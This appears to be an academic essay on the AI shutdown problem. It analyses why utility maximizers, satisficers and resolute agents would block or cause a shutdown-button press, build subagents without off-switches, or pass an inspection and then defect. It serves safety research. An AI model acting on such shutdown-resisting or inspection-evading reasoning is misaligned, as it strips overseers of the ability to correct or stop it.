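# Replacing the utility maximizer with policies or dispositions as an answer to impossibility theorems about agents

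## The theorems and the agent they assume

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that gives every outcome a number, its utility, and always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The model comes from economics and decision theory, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its standard form in 1944. AI safety researchers later used it to model very capable machines, and proved that under assumptions that look harmless, such an agent will stop people from switching it off, or in some cases will get itself switched off on purpose. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a related result about gathering power.

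A common reply is that these theorems describe the wrong kind of agent. A machine might accept any option that is good enough, pick at random among the better actions a trusted person would take, or have a trained tendency to stop when someone asks. Whether the theorems still apply to such a machine depends on their assumptions, and some of them assume less than the phrase "utility maximizer" suggests.

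A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does, or with what probability it does each thing, in every situation it can meet. A maximizer gains nothing by randomizing. If one option is worth 9 and another 5, tossing a coin between them is worth 7, so the agent does better by taking the 9. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) contains the general argument, which is that expected utility is linear in a policy's probabilities, so some deterministic policy is always among the best. A disposition is narrower than a policy. It is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as some drivers' tendency to stop at every red light, even on an empty road.

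A no-go theorem is a proof that no agent of a stated kind can have every property on a stated list. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject a premise, but doing so usually has drawbacks. For instance, decision theorists have argued that an agent that violates certain premises will accept a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.

### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems or rewrites its own code.

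A maximizer does none of this by default. The agent will usually get more of whatever its utility function rewards if it keeps running with the same function, so it counts both shutdown and reprogramming as losses. This holds even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it evaluates the proposed change by the goal it already has.

Soares and colleagues considered two quick repairs and rejected both. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, so that it has a reason to listen to people. Their counterexample is an agent tasked with maximizing the internal satisfaction of all humans. It would study people closely to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The second is to add penalties for deception and for blocking the off-switch,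 which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An agent that still stands to gain from deceiving its programmers will search for a form of influence that the penalty's definition misses.

They then cut the problem down to a single button. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the shutdown button or do not, and the agent, having seen which, takes a final action. The designer has two utility functions to combine: U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. The combined function U should meet five conditions:

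1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximizes U_N.

### The button example

An example shows why conditions 2 and 3 are in tension. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from running and 0 from being shut down. The programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, but the agent can block the button beforehand, which reduces its utility by 1. Leaving the button alone gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while blocking it gives 10 − 1 = 9. The maximizer therefore blocks the button, and would do so whenever blocking reduced its utility by less than 5.

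The designer can raise the value of shutdown only up to a limit. If the agent can also press its own button, again losing 1 unit of utility, the options compare as follows.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it | A maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | blocks |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | leaves it alone |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 | presses it |

Soares and colleagues proved both halves of this pattern in general. If the payoff for shutdown is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make a button press less likely, and if the payoff is too high, it will do the same to make a press more likely. The second failure may be worse, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

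With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone for any shutdown value between 8 and 12. This range exists only because tampering carries a utility penalty. If the penalty is 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2, and if there is no penalty, it shrinks to the single value 10.

### Utility indifference and its failures

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, addresses that point. The Arbital entry *Utility indifference* explains that adding a constant to a utility function does not change the choices it leads to. A designer can therefore add a compensation to the utility of shutting down, making it equal to the utility of continuing to run, without changing how the agent goes about shutting down. In the example the compensation is 10, so leaving the button alone yields 10 and blocking it yields 9, and the agent leaves it alone. *'Indifference' methods for managing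 agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later described a family of such methods. Some make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence that event. Others make the agent behave as if an event could never happen, or move it smoothly from one reward function to another.

A fixed compensation does not last. If the agent wins a lottery and running is now worth 100, leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 and blocking yields 99. Soares and colleagues therefore worked with a version that recomputes the compensation for every first action *a*:

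$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

The designer adds f(a) to U_S. The first term of f(a) gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the expected utility the shutdown branch already had. Both branches now have the same expected value, so the agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; *a*] alone. After a press it shuts down, as condition 1 requires. Before a press it behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is sure nobody will press the button, which is one reading of condition 5. It will not give up any utility merely to change the probability of a press.

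The formula that achieves this also creates problems, the simplest of which is a tie. In the button example, suppose the agent can disconnect the button without losing any utility. Disconnecting it and leaving it alone both yield 10, so the utility function does not determine which the agent does. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) showed this tie in a simulated car factory whose agent had a refined version of the compensation. When tampering with the button lost 1 percent of a time step's production, the agent left it alone. When tampering had no effect on production, the simulator listed leaving the button, pressing it and disabling it as equally good. When tampering raised production by 1 percent, the agent tampered. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) found a related weakness in a cruder scheme, which compensates the agent with the utility it expects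 at the moment it reaches the button. Such an agent can still have an incentive to take a route on which it never reaches the button.

The failure over subagents is worse. Suppose the agent can build its machinery with or without an off-switch. With one, the machinery brings in 10 if nobody presses the button. Without one, it brings in 10.01, but a press leads to a disaster worth −1000 under U_S. The compensation for the second design rises to 1010.01, which offsets the disaster, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore builds the machinery without the off-switch. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the gain and however large the disaster, so condition 4 fails completely. Arbital applies the same reasoning to an agent that can rewrite its own code, concluding that it would not keep its shutdown function.

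The agent also has an incentive to do what Soares and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm to press the shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because it counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin has come up heads. So it builds the arm. This is harmless with a coin toss, but when the stakes are higher, the same reasoning favours wild gambles by an agent that has arranged its own shutdown for every outcome but the best.

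Soares and colleagues thought that using counterfactual reasoning instead of conditional probabilities might fix the problem with the arm. They were less hopeful about subagents, because the compensation that hides the disaster is also what makes the agent indifferent. They also saw a tension between conditions 4 and 5. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button cannot spend resources on preserving its shutdown behaviour, unless U_N happens to reward that. Near the end of the paper, they say that further solutions may mean giving up utility maximization altogether, and that it is unclear what could replace it.

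Holtman's agent is still a utility maximizer, but its corrected reward function sits inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else can alter it. He attributes part of the earlier negative result to a model that puts the utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. With an added penalty, the agent keeps enough working equipment to carry out a shutdown and avoids building a second assembly line that ignores the stop signal. Holtman states that the design meets all five conditions, but the fourth rests partly on his assumption that advanced agents will want control over their subagents. The design itself gives the agent no incentive to make a subagent stoppable if that subagent produces only engines, because U_S counts only finished cars. The design also keeps the odd planning that comes with indifference. In one run, the agent stops production to improve an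 assembly line just before the button press and never uses the improvement. The design makes progress on the original problem, but other kinds of agent are still worth looking for.

### Thornley's theorem

The results so far concern ways of writing a utility function. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved a theorem about preferences that needs no utility function. He also states the problem more simply, as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

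The agent has three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which makes one less likely, or try to cause a press, which makes one more likely. These actions have no other effects. The agent compares lotteries, which are sets of possible histories with a probability for each. The word "prefers" describes how the agent is disposed to choose and implies nothing about feelings. The theorem has six premises.

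1. *Option Set Independence.* How the agent ranks two lotteries does not depend on what else is available. If it ranks running above shutdown when those are the only options, it still does so when a third appears.
2. *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each possible action, and judges the action by that prediction. It looks at least one step ahead.
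3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* If two histories differ only in whether the agent tampered with the button, it does not care which of them happens. It may care very much about whether it keeps running.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If X and Y are equally good to the agent, moving probability from one to the other inside a larger gamble makes no difference. A gamble with 10 percent X, 40 percent Y and 50 percent Z is then as good as one with 30, 20 and 50.
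5. *Transitivity.* If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a gamble between them that gives X the larger share of the probability.

An agent that satisfies all six premises will reliably try to prevent a button press whenever it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause a press when its preference is reversed. In the proof, Backward Induction turns the three actions into gambles between the same two prospects, running and shutdown. The third, fourth and fifth premises ensure that running after tampering is as good as running after leaving the button alone, and likewise for shutdown. Better Chances then requires the agent to choose whichever action makes the preferred prospect most likely. In a version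 of the button example where blocking has no downside, an agent that prefers running will block the button because doing so raises the chance of running from 50 to 100 percent.

So an agent of this kind leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between running and shutdown. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that this is rare among useful agents. The theorem adds Completeness, the premise that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short or a long history ahead of it, and find between zero and five facts in either. Among histories of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 pairs of one short and one long history, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, because it cannot be indifferent between one short history and two long ones that it ranks differently.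 In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

The first result makes the simplifying assumption that tampering is free, so it does not cover the original button example, where tampering has a cost of 1. The Third Theorem covers tampering that has a cost. It shows that an agent willing to accept less now for more later will in some cases also sacrifice something now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and that the more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice. Patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful, so a designer cannot simply remove it.

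Thornley uses the theorems to look for ways around them. For each premise, he asks whether one could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would keep the agent open to shutdown. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think one step ahead, and Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Violating Transitivity or the fourth premise might be feasible, but it is hard to see how that would help. Training an agent to be averse to tampering would violate the third premise, but the aversion might not be general and strong enough to hold in new situations. Agents with Armstrong's compensation violate Option Set Independence, but they have the failures already described. Thornley's own project at the time was to violate Completeness, though he found no premise for which the answer to both questions was clearly yes. Thorstad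 (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns when people ask it to stop.

Besides the six assumptions, the framework itself assumes that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another available one. Some of the proposed replacements for the maximizer violate this assumption. Such an agent may prefer blocking the button to leaving it alone, and still not reliably block it.

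### Why "it is not a maximizer" settles little

An agent can satisfy all six of Thornley's premises without having a utility function, so it is not enough to object that real machines do not maximize expected utility. Another problem with the objection is that the word "maximizer" can be applied to anything.

Any fixed policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to a complete history if the agent followed the policy at every step, and 0 if it did not. Following the policy then guarantees a score of 1, the highest possible. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, and maximizes a utility function that rewards it for twitching as it does. An agent that accepts shutdown and an agent that fights it are both maximizers in this sense. The construction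 also covers policies that choose at random, if every history the policy could produce scores 1. But then the random policy only ties with many others, and the utility function doesn't explain why the agent does one thing a tenth of the time and another the rest.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this observation to argue that a system need not pursue goals in any worrying sense just because someone can model it as an expected utility maximizer. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* grants that the argument is sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts likewise accepts the observation but resists the conclusion. Shah seems right about the logic, but the observation has very little effect on the shutdown theorems.

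This is because the button example and the all-purpose construction assign utilities to different things. In the button example, running has utility 10 and shutdown has utility 0, however the agent got there. The all-purpose construction scores whole histories, including the agent's own actions. It can represent the policy "never touch the button" by giving utility 1 to histories that follow the policy and 0 to those that don't. Two histories that differ only in whether the agent tampered then have different utilities, so the agent is not indifferent between them and Thornley's third premise is false of it. The policy is safe and maximizes a utility function, yet it contradicts no theorem, because the theorem's conclusion depends on restricting what the agent may care about.

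We cannot predict whether a system will block a button or leave it alone just from the claim that every agent must be maximizing something, or from the claim that the system has dispositions in place of a utility function. Changing the description matters only if it changes the forecast for some decision. That decision may be one nobody has observed yet, since two descriptions can give the same forecast for every button in the laboratory and different forecasts for the next one.

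Three questions therefore apply to every proposed replacement:

- Which premise does it drop? This may be one of the six, or Completeness, or the link between preference and choice.
- What does the new agent do in the button example, where leaving the button alone yields 5 and blocking it yields 9?
- Does the difficulty come back, and if so, how? It might return through a tie, through a subagent that lacks the safe behaviour, or through the agent's rewriting of its own decision rule. It might also return as a loss of competence so large that nobody would want to build the agent.

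## Choosing a whole policy in advance

The oldest replacement for the maximizer comes from decision theory. An agent that picks the best option at every moment can still face what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a "dynamic choice problem", a series of choices that serves the agent's concerns poorly even though each choice seems to suit them. One remedy is to choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it, even when another option later looks better.

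### A money pump, step by step

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a professor negotiating a job in 1955. The dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the better title outweighs a small difference in pay. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is a lot of money, so her preferences are cyclic.

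She starts with the full professorship. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. She now has the job she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

A professor who knows the dean's scheme can avoid this by looking ahead, using backward induction. Suppose for simplicity that only the last swap has a fee. She knows that if she ever holds the associate post, she will pay to swap it for the full professorship. Accepting the associate post would therefore leave her with the full professorship minus $20, which she likes less than the assistant post. So she stops at the assistant post and pays nothing.

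Gustafsson has another version that works against people with foresight. The dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate post, free of charge.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant post, free of charge.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship without paying. But if she were offered the assistant post, she would take it, since she prefers it to the full professorship. Refusing the associate post therefore means ending up as an assistant professor, so she would accept the associate post, which she prefers. Refusing to pay the $20 then means ending up as an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she pays. Gustafsson extends the series of offers until the loss exceeds $1,000,000.

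Critics of backward induction object that it assumes people will keep choosing rationally even after they have made a mistake. This version only requires the professor to trust her own rationality at points she can reach without having chosen irrationally.

### Resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute professor decides before the negotiation to refuse all three offers. When the dean offers the assistant post, she would take it if she were considering it afresh, but she sticks to her plan and ends up with the full professorship and all her money.

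She still likes the assistant post more, so her preferences do not make this plan the best one, but they do rule out paying the fee. Gustafsson describes a rule for choosing within a cycle. It rejects an option if some alternative beats both that option and everything that option beats. The free full professorship beats both the $20 version and the associate post, which is the only thing the $20 version beats. Under this rule, a resolute professor could plan to end up with any of the three jobs, but not to pay for one she already has.

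Resolute choice drops the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. The backward induction above relies on this premise because it assumes that the professor will consider the assistant post as if she had never made a plan. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires resoluteness because he thinks rationality applies to actions one at a time.

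### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

David Gauthier made a similar proposal about dealings between people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, a player gets:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
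| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a game played only once, defecting gets a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it is better either way. But two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Gauthier calls such a player a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with people who share that disposition and to defect against everyone else. In MacIntosh's outline of the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, acquiring the disposition is rational because it gives the highest utility one can practically get in dealings with similar people, and acting on it is then rational too. If players can identify each other's dispositions perfectly, two constrained maximizers get 3 each, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1 against any opponent.

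People can't read each other perfectly, and the argument depends on how well they can. Suppose half of a population are constrained maximizers. They recognize each other 80 percent of the time, and both defect when they don't. They also mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own 20 percent of the time, and then cooperate while the other defects. A constrained maximizer averages 1.7 in this population and a straightforward one 1.4. But if constrained maximizers mistake straightforward ones for their own 40 percent of the time, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and the straightforward maximizers do better. For constrained maximizers to do better when they are half the population, they have to be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognize each other as to make this mistake. When they are a tenth of the population, they have to be more than 6.5 times as likely.

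*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) refines Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, and still finds it defective. Franssen argues that the model may work only for a single newcomer to a population of simple rule-followers. If the others also choose their dispositions strategically, the newcomer can't treat the share of cooperators as fixed. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) describes the choice of a self-constraining disposition as the part of Gauthier's programme that has met the most scepticism, and points out that he never specified a mechanism for it.

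### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) gives a good test of whether anyone can keep to a plan of this kind. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and if you pass, the money is in your account by ten in the morning and is yours to keep whether or not you drink the toxin.

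You would happily drink the toxin and be ill for a day if drinking it earned you a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You can see this in advance, so you expect not to drink. That means you don't really intend to drink, and you fail the scan. Kavka's contract also rules out the obvious tricks, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

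In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not you later drink it. The offer gives you a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself, so people cannot intend whatever they want to, just as they cannot believe whatever they want to.

The professor and the constrained maximizer have the same problem, because each has to carry out a policy after it has had its intended effect. The professor has already avoided the fee when the dean offers the assistant post, and the other player has already formed an opinion of the constrained maximizer when it makes its move.

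*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent opponents of the view that an ordinary person cannot win the money. Gauthier holds that drinking is part of the best available course of action, which includes forming the intention and getting the million, and that this is a reason to drink. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects this argument and another one for the claim that a rational intention makes the intended act rational.

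### Does the agent have a reason to keep to the plan?

The main objection to all these proposals is that an agent needs a reason to follow its plan at the moment when doing so is worse. Gustafsson presses this objection by asking what happens inside a resolute agent at that moment.

The agent might act against its own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference is supposed to cover everything the agent cares about, including any value it sees in keeping to plans. Alternatively, making the plan might change the agent's preferences, so that the professor no longer wants the assistant post. This saves her money only by removing the cycle, so it supports the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational. Or the plan might make it impossible for her to accept the dean's later offers. She then has an extra option, binding herself in advance, which the original problem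 didn't include. The dean could also make this option too expensive to be worth taking.

Finally, the agent might care about sticking to its plans for its own sake. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs. The reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having adopted it is not a further reason to follow it.

McClennen answers, as Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, that the later self isn't completely independent of the earlier one, and has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice gives the best outcome overall. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* adds that the plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it. The agent can defend it on the grounds that coordinating choices over time saves resources that both selves value.

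This is a good argument for a general habit of keeping to plans, since the habit benefits a person repeatedly. It is less convincing for the toxin puzzle, where by the afternoon drinking the toxin would only make the person ill. Gustafsson makes a similar point about plans in general. When the agent adopts a plan, following it is better than never having adopted it, but later the agent compares following the plan with abandoning it, and abandoning it is better.

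Gustafsson seems to have the stronger argument about what is rational, but that does not settle what kinds of agent are possible. Someone who builds an artificial agent can give it a policy directly, whether or not the agent would have a reason for every act the policy requires. Kavka had to exclude the hypnotist because hypnosis would work, and a programmer is in roughly the hypnotist's position. So the objection does not rule out building a resolute agent, though it does suggest that an agent free to reconsider at every step would not stay resolute for long.

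### Maximization one level up

A constrained maximizer doesn't maximize utility when it makes its move, but Gauthier argues for becoming one because the disposition yields a payoff of 3 rather than 1. His argument still relies on maximizing utility, but over dispositions instead of acts. A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald suggests that this is hard to avoid.

In Wald's framework, someone doesn't know which of several possible states the world is in. They see some data and follow a rule that turns the data into an action, possibly with some randomness. The *risk* of a rule in a state is its average loss if that state is the true one. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A rule is *Bayesian* if it has the lowest average risk under some prior probabilities for the states.

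For example, suppose a doctor knows that a patient has one of two diseases, but not which. Each disease has its own drug, with a loss of 0 if the doctor picks the right one and 10 otherwise. A third drug treats both diseases imperfectly, with a loss of 6 either way. Tossing a coin between the two specific drugs gives an average loss of 5 whichever disease the patient has, so the coin toss dominates the third drug. If the third drug's loss were 4 instead, nothing would dominate it. It would also be the Bayesian choice for a doctor who thinks the two diseases equally likely, since either specific drug would have an average loss of 5.

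Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under some weak conditions, for any rule that isn't Bayesian, there is a Bayesian rule whose risk is no higher in any state.

The proof is easiest to picture with two states. Each rule is a point on a graph, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical axis. Tossing a weighted coin between two rules gives any point on the line segment between them, so the set of possible points is convex. The admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. Every point on that edge has a straight line through it that keeps the whole set on one side. The slope of this line gives a weight to each state. Neither weight can be negative, because raising a rule's risk in either state never takes it across the line. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, they are prior probabilities,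 and the rule at that point has the lowest average risk under them. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives this proof for any finite number of states, if all risks are finite.

In such finite problems, every admissible rule is Bayesian for some prior, and every Bayesian rule is admissible if its prior gives each state a positive probability. The last condition matters because a doctor who is certain that the patient has one disease will not care how badly a rule does if the patient has the other.

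The match between admissible and Bayesian rules is looser when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, note that it fails even for finite-dimensional parameter spaces, such as when the unknown can be any real number. Under some regularity conditions, admissible rules are limits of Bayesian rules, but such limits are not always admissible or Bayesian. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, recover an exact match without regularity conditions by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A rule is then admissible exactly when it is Bayesian for a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability.

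Wald's theorem takes the losses as given, so it doesn't limit what an agent may care about. An agent could, for example, care whether it has tampered with a shutdown button. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, since a lookup table can be admissible. It doesn't require a single set of beliefs either, because, as Polson and Zantedeschi point out, an admissible rule may be Bayesian under a different prior for each amount of data.

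The theorem also doesn't help the professor, because her preferences run in a circle and no assignment of losses to the three contracts can reproduce them. But it seriously limits what an agent with fixed losses can gain by choosing policies instead of acts. In a finite problem, an agent that avoids dominated policies ends up with a policy that some Bayesian maximizer would also have been willing to choose.

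### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many writers on AI safety have gone further than Wald. They claim that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. They also claim that advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies, and conclude that these systems will be expected utility maximizers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to this view, refers to a very large family of "coherence theorems" that support expected utility.

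In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the theorems usually cited for the claim and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it is not about dominated strategies, and neither are the similar theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options consistently.

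Thornley objects that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false of a real machine. For instance, an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning it has no ranking for some pairs of options, can protect itself from money pumps by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. He shows that if the agent knows what offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen later formalized the idea, and Bales argued that behaving like an expected utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

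The strongest reply is the one Gustafsson had already made in his book. Thornley's policy is a mild form of resolute choice, in which the agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to do otherwise. Gustafsson argues that once the better option is gone, the agent has no reason to avoid the worse one, because nothing still available is better. Rationality therefore can't require the policy, and an agent without it can be exploited as long as its preferences are incomplete.

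This would be a problem for a theory of rationality, but Thornley is making a prediction about machines, and a machine could follow the policy even if rationality doesn't require it. Another difficulty is that each refusal rules out everything worse than the refused option, so over time the agent's choices come to look more like those of an agent with complete preferences. That could take a very long time, though, or never happen.

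Thornley is right that no theorem rules out competent agents that aren't maximizers. Money pumps still matter, because an agent that often gets exploited has something to gain from changing how it chooses, and so do the people who train it. But the strength of that incentive depends on how often anyone makes such offers, and an agent can respond to it either by becoming a maximizer or by adopting a better policy.

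### Back to the button

In the button example, the agent makes only one decision before the programmers act, so choosing a plan is the same as choosing an act. An agent that has given up backward induction but ranks whole policies by expected utility still compares 9 for blocking the button with 5 for leaving it alone, and blocks it. If it is resolute, it will also stick to that plan.

Gauthier's argument does make a difference if people can inspect the agent first. Suppose the programmers examine it before switching it on, and refuse to run it if they conclude it would block the button. An agent they never run gets 0. A disposition to leave the button alone is then worth 5, and a disposition to block it is worth 9 times the chance of passing the examination. If the programmers catch half of all blockers, blocking is worth 4.5, so the agent does better leaving the button alone. It does better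 as a blocker if they catch fewer than about 44 percent. At 30 percent, for example, blocking is worth 6.3.

Once the examination is over, even an agent that chose the cooperative disposition is like someone who has already won Kavka's million. Blocking the button is again worth 9, and leaving it alone is worth 5. A resolute agent still leaves the button alone, but one that reconsiders blocks it. The programmers therefore need both an examination that is hard to fool and an agent that doesn't reconsider afterwards. Without the examination, and with the same utilities, an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected utility will block the button.

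## Satisficers: accepting what is good enough

A satisficer is an agent that avoids maximization by accepting any option whose expected utility passes a threshold, even if it knows of a better one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't compare every option. In the standard version, which *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes, the agent searches until it finds an option above its aspiration level, then sticks with it.

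The hope was that such an agent would have no reason to do anything extreme. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong 2011) explains this with the stock example of an agent that makes paperclips. A maximizer would turn everything it could reach into paperclips. Capping its utility doesn't help much, because it would then keep recounting its paperclips to become slightly more certain that it had enough. A satisficer with a target expected utility of 9 is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips. A commenter on the post added that a satisficer might make modest requests rather than try to take over the world, because people would resist and the attempt could fail.

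### A threshold in the button example

In the button example, leaving the button alone yields 5 and blocking it yields 9. With a threshold of 6, blocking is the only option that passes, so the satisficer blocks the button. With a threshold of 4, both options pass, and the definition doesn't determine which one the agent takes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) has the satisficer choose among all passing options with equal probability, so it would block the button half the time.

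This improves on the maximizer, which always blocks. A satisficer can meet all six of Thornley's premises because it drops the link between preference and choice.

The improvement depends on the chance of a press, which the example sets at 50 percent. Suppose the programmers notice something alarming and the chance rises to 70 percent. Leaving the button alone is then worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3, while blocking it is still worth 9, so a satisficer with a threshold of 4 is certain to block. It accepts leaving the button alone only while the chance of a press is at most 60 percent, which makes it least reliable when the programmers are most likely to need the button. A threshold of 0 would avoid this, but the agent would then accept plans that achieve nothing.

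The number of options also matters. If the agent knows nine ways to block the button, each worth 9, and only one way to leave it alone, an agent that chooses at random among acceptable options will block it nine times in ten.

Some people use "satisficer" for an agent that maximizes a capped utility function, but that agent does worse. If no outcome can be worth more than 4, leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 4 = 2 and blocking it yields 4, so the agent always blocks. The same happens with any positive cap, because blocking guarantees the capped amount.

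### Becoming a maximizer, or building one

Armstrong argues that even a true satisficer can easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer. An agent that maximizes a utility function achieves at least as much expected utility as one that satisfices it, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. So if the satisficer has a strategy that passes the threshold, it will also pass by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the strategy. When the strategy is complicated and the agent can easily change its own code, rewriting itself is simpler than carrying out the strategy directly.

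A reader objected that a satisficer whose expected utility is already high enough has no incentive to change. Armstrong answered that rewriting itself into a maximizer is an acceptable act for the satisficer. Both are right, since the satisficer has no incentive to become a maximizer but its decision rule allows it to.

A satisficer sometimes has a positive reason to become a maximizer. Another reader, BruceyB, described a satisficer called Sally who has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which misses her target. She can meet it only by rewriting herself as a maximizer, who would hold out for the 10 and so expect 0.5 × 8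 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

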